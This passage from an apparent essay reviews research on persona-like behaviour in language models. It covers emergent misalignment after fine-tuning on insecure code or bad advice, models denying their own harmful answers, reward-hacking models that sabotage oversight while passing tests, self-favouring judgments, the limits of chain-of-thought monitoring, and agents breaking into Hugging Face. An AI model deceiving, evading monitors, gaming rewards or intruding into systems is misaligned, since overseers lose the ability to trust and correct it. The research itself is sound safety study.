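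One experiment counts against the simplest version of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the model was asked to solve a problem about dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). When the model completed the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants it consistently favoured the task that Claude prefers, whereas the same model before post-training typically gave each side of the coin about 50%. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. This could mean that the network itself has preferences or only that the character's traits leak into other text, and Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which.

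### Emergent misalignment as a test

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The insecure-code experiment is a good test of the persona selection model because insecure code and hostility to people have little in common except the kind of person who might be responsible for both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice in the same areas did not.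 When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many simpler features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

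They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, which gives a model a score for each answer but no example to copy. Rewarding wrong answers also produced misalignment in this model, and its chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A score contains very little information, so the details of the character must have come from the model itself.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Training the models on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of their answers to test questions misaligned. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature raised the figure to 62%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models for which the paper reports this check.

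Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful plans. Training a model on these human-written documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This makes sense if a model has to learn something about the Assistant to become misaligned, since a story about a villain contains little information about who is answering the user's questions. The style of the machine-written text may also have mattered, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

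Other results suggest that "a malicious character takes over" is too simple an explanation. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when these three versions answered each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

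The version trained on insecure code also had trouble identifying its harmful answers as its own. When it was shown one of its own answers beside an invented alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when its answer was very harmful. A company that checked for misalignment by asking a model about itself would have passed this version.

People who do harm often think of themselves as good, so even this behaviour could count as human-like. But if the persona selection model can explain both a system that admits to being harmful and one that denies it, neither result is a strong test of that account. Weckauff and colleagues note that it does not predict how coherent the new character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep characters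 apart. After such training, models playing a role gave more extreme answers to questionnaires, and their answers varied more when a question was repeated.

The misbehaviour is at least partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the harmful training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues largely reversed the effect by training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. They warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to remove.

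Emergent misalignment therefore supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that the bad behaviour of today's models has human origins. It supports their optimism less, because the harmful characters are already in the model and a narrow mistake in training can bring them out.

### Does GPT-4o justify its own actions?

If models pick up human faults, self-justification may be one of them. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, and often change the belief. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji explains in Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) that a smoker who learns that smoking is deadly may look for flaws in the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who smokes.

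*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran, Banaji and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with a standard procedure in which researchers gently persuade participants to argue for a view they don't hold. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its own assessment of him. Its ratings moved toward the essay's position, even though the researchers had told it not to base them on the essay, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*.

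This could simply be the essay's influence on the text that follows. A second experiment had a more surprising result. Some prompts were worded as if GPT-4o could choose which essay to write, and these produced larger shifts than a direct instruction did. Choice has the same effect on people, and psychologists' explanation is that someone who was told to write an essay has an excuse for it. Lehr and colleagues call the result a functional analogue of a human-like self, but add that it isn't clear how closely the mechanism matches the human one.

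Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that neither cognition nor dissonance is needed to explain the effect. Lehr and colleagues had argued that if the essay merely influenced later text, the offer of a choice should make no difference. Cummins and colleagues object that everything a language model writes depends on its input text, which includes the offer of a choice.

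The persona selection model could explain how this works. Someone who freely chooses to write in praise of Putin probably likes him more than someone who was told to. A network that predicts what the writer will say next should therefore predict a warmer rating of Putin after a free choice, and it needs nothing like discomfort to do so. If this is right, GPT-4o shows the human pattern because it is good at inferring what people are like from what they do.

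The practical risk could be similar either way. An agent that works alone for hours might take a doubtful step and then judge later ones more leniently because of it. The essays about Putin don't show that this happens, and the effect should disappear in a new conversation that doesn't contain the essay, whereas a person's changed opinion may last. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, Banaji and Lehr later reported a related fault, which they call "self-love", in versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. If models do favour themselves, one copy of a model may be too lenient when a developer uses it to check another copy's work.

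### Why training on checkable tasks may weaken the resemblance

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards any method that gives the right answer, including one that no person would choose. If human-style methods succeed just as often, they earn the same reward, so training does not push the model away from them. The resemblance should therefore weaken most on tasks where other methods work better than human ones.

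Marks and colleagues accept that training could teach a language model to pursue goals in a way that doesn't come from simulating a human character. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so their skill at pursuing a goal can't come from a human character. But a language model starts this training with a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals, rather than with random weights. Adapting that ability is probably easier than developing a new one, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

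They expect this argument to weaken if developers spend far more on post-training, or train models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their impression from working with the models is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide, though they did not measure this.

Experiments suggest that training models to reward hack, or earn reward by cheating instead of doing the task, can cause harm that is hard to notice. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. After standard safety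 training, their model behaved well in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The same study suggests that human ideas about cheating still shape how the model behaves. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the model's association between reward hacking and being bad. What people think of cheating should not affect a system that pursues only its score.

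In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't clearly show whether resembling humans makes dangerous behaviour more or less likely, because human hackers break into companies too, and a system with alien aims might do the same if that helped it achieve them.

### Can people still read a model's reasoning?

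Many plans for safe AI rely on monitoring, in which people or other models read a system's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring would have given warning about Wang and colleagues' o3-mini, which mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its chain of thought. But monitoring works only if the model's written reasoning remains readable and reflects what the model is going to do.

A language model's reasoning is not guaranteed to be readable or easy to monitor. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable.

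The persona selection model doesn't clearly predict whether the chain of thought will stay readable. Marks and colleagues reason that if a network treats the chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking, the text should stay readable, because people's thoughts are readable when they write them down. If the network treats it as scratch paper for a calculation, training could turn the text into a code that people can't read.

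Reasoning can be less readable without being less human, just as one person's lecture notes can be hard for another to follow. But less readable reasoning weakens forecasts that rely on catching dangerous plans early. Anyone who expects human-like models to be safe because people can inspect their reasoning needs evidence that this will remain possible, and the models' human-like answers don't provide it.

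Researchers may be able to rely on checks of a model's internal activity instead. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests. Marks and colleagues hope that such checks will keep working, because a model that deceives someone should use much the same internal features that represent deceitful people in text. This hope depends on the resemblance, because if training creates ways of deceiving that no person uses, human text won't contain examples to help researchers find the right features.

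### Danger from systems that are not generally intelligent

An AI system need not match people at everything to be dangerous. One participant in an online discussion of AI forecasts was unconvinced that general intelligence is near, but thought it a mistake to conclude that the risk is small. A system with a language model's uneven abilities could become very powerful in some areas while remaining far below people in others.

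Today's models already have uneven abilities. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could complete long software tasks but failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Someone who wants to use a model to attack computer systems has little need for it to be good at unfamiliar games.

A forecast of general intelligence is therefore not a forecast of risk. If D is a disaster caused by AI before some date and G is the arrival of general intelligence before that date, then

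P(D) = P(D | G) × P(G) + P(D | not G) × P(not G).

Suppose a forecaster thinks general intelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and that the chance of disaster is 10% if it arrives and 2% if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 3.6%, and nearly half of it comes from futures without general intelligence. A forecaster who considered only general intelligence would put the risk at 2%. These numbers are invented, but leaving out the other futures is correct only if systems short of general intelligence cannot cause a disaster.

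Uneven abilities also make a model's danger harder to judge by human standards. An employer can usually assume that a computer security expert also understands how a break-in would affect its victims and knows the laws against it. With a language model, evaluators have to test for each kind of knowledge separately, and also test whether the model acts on what it knows.
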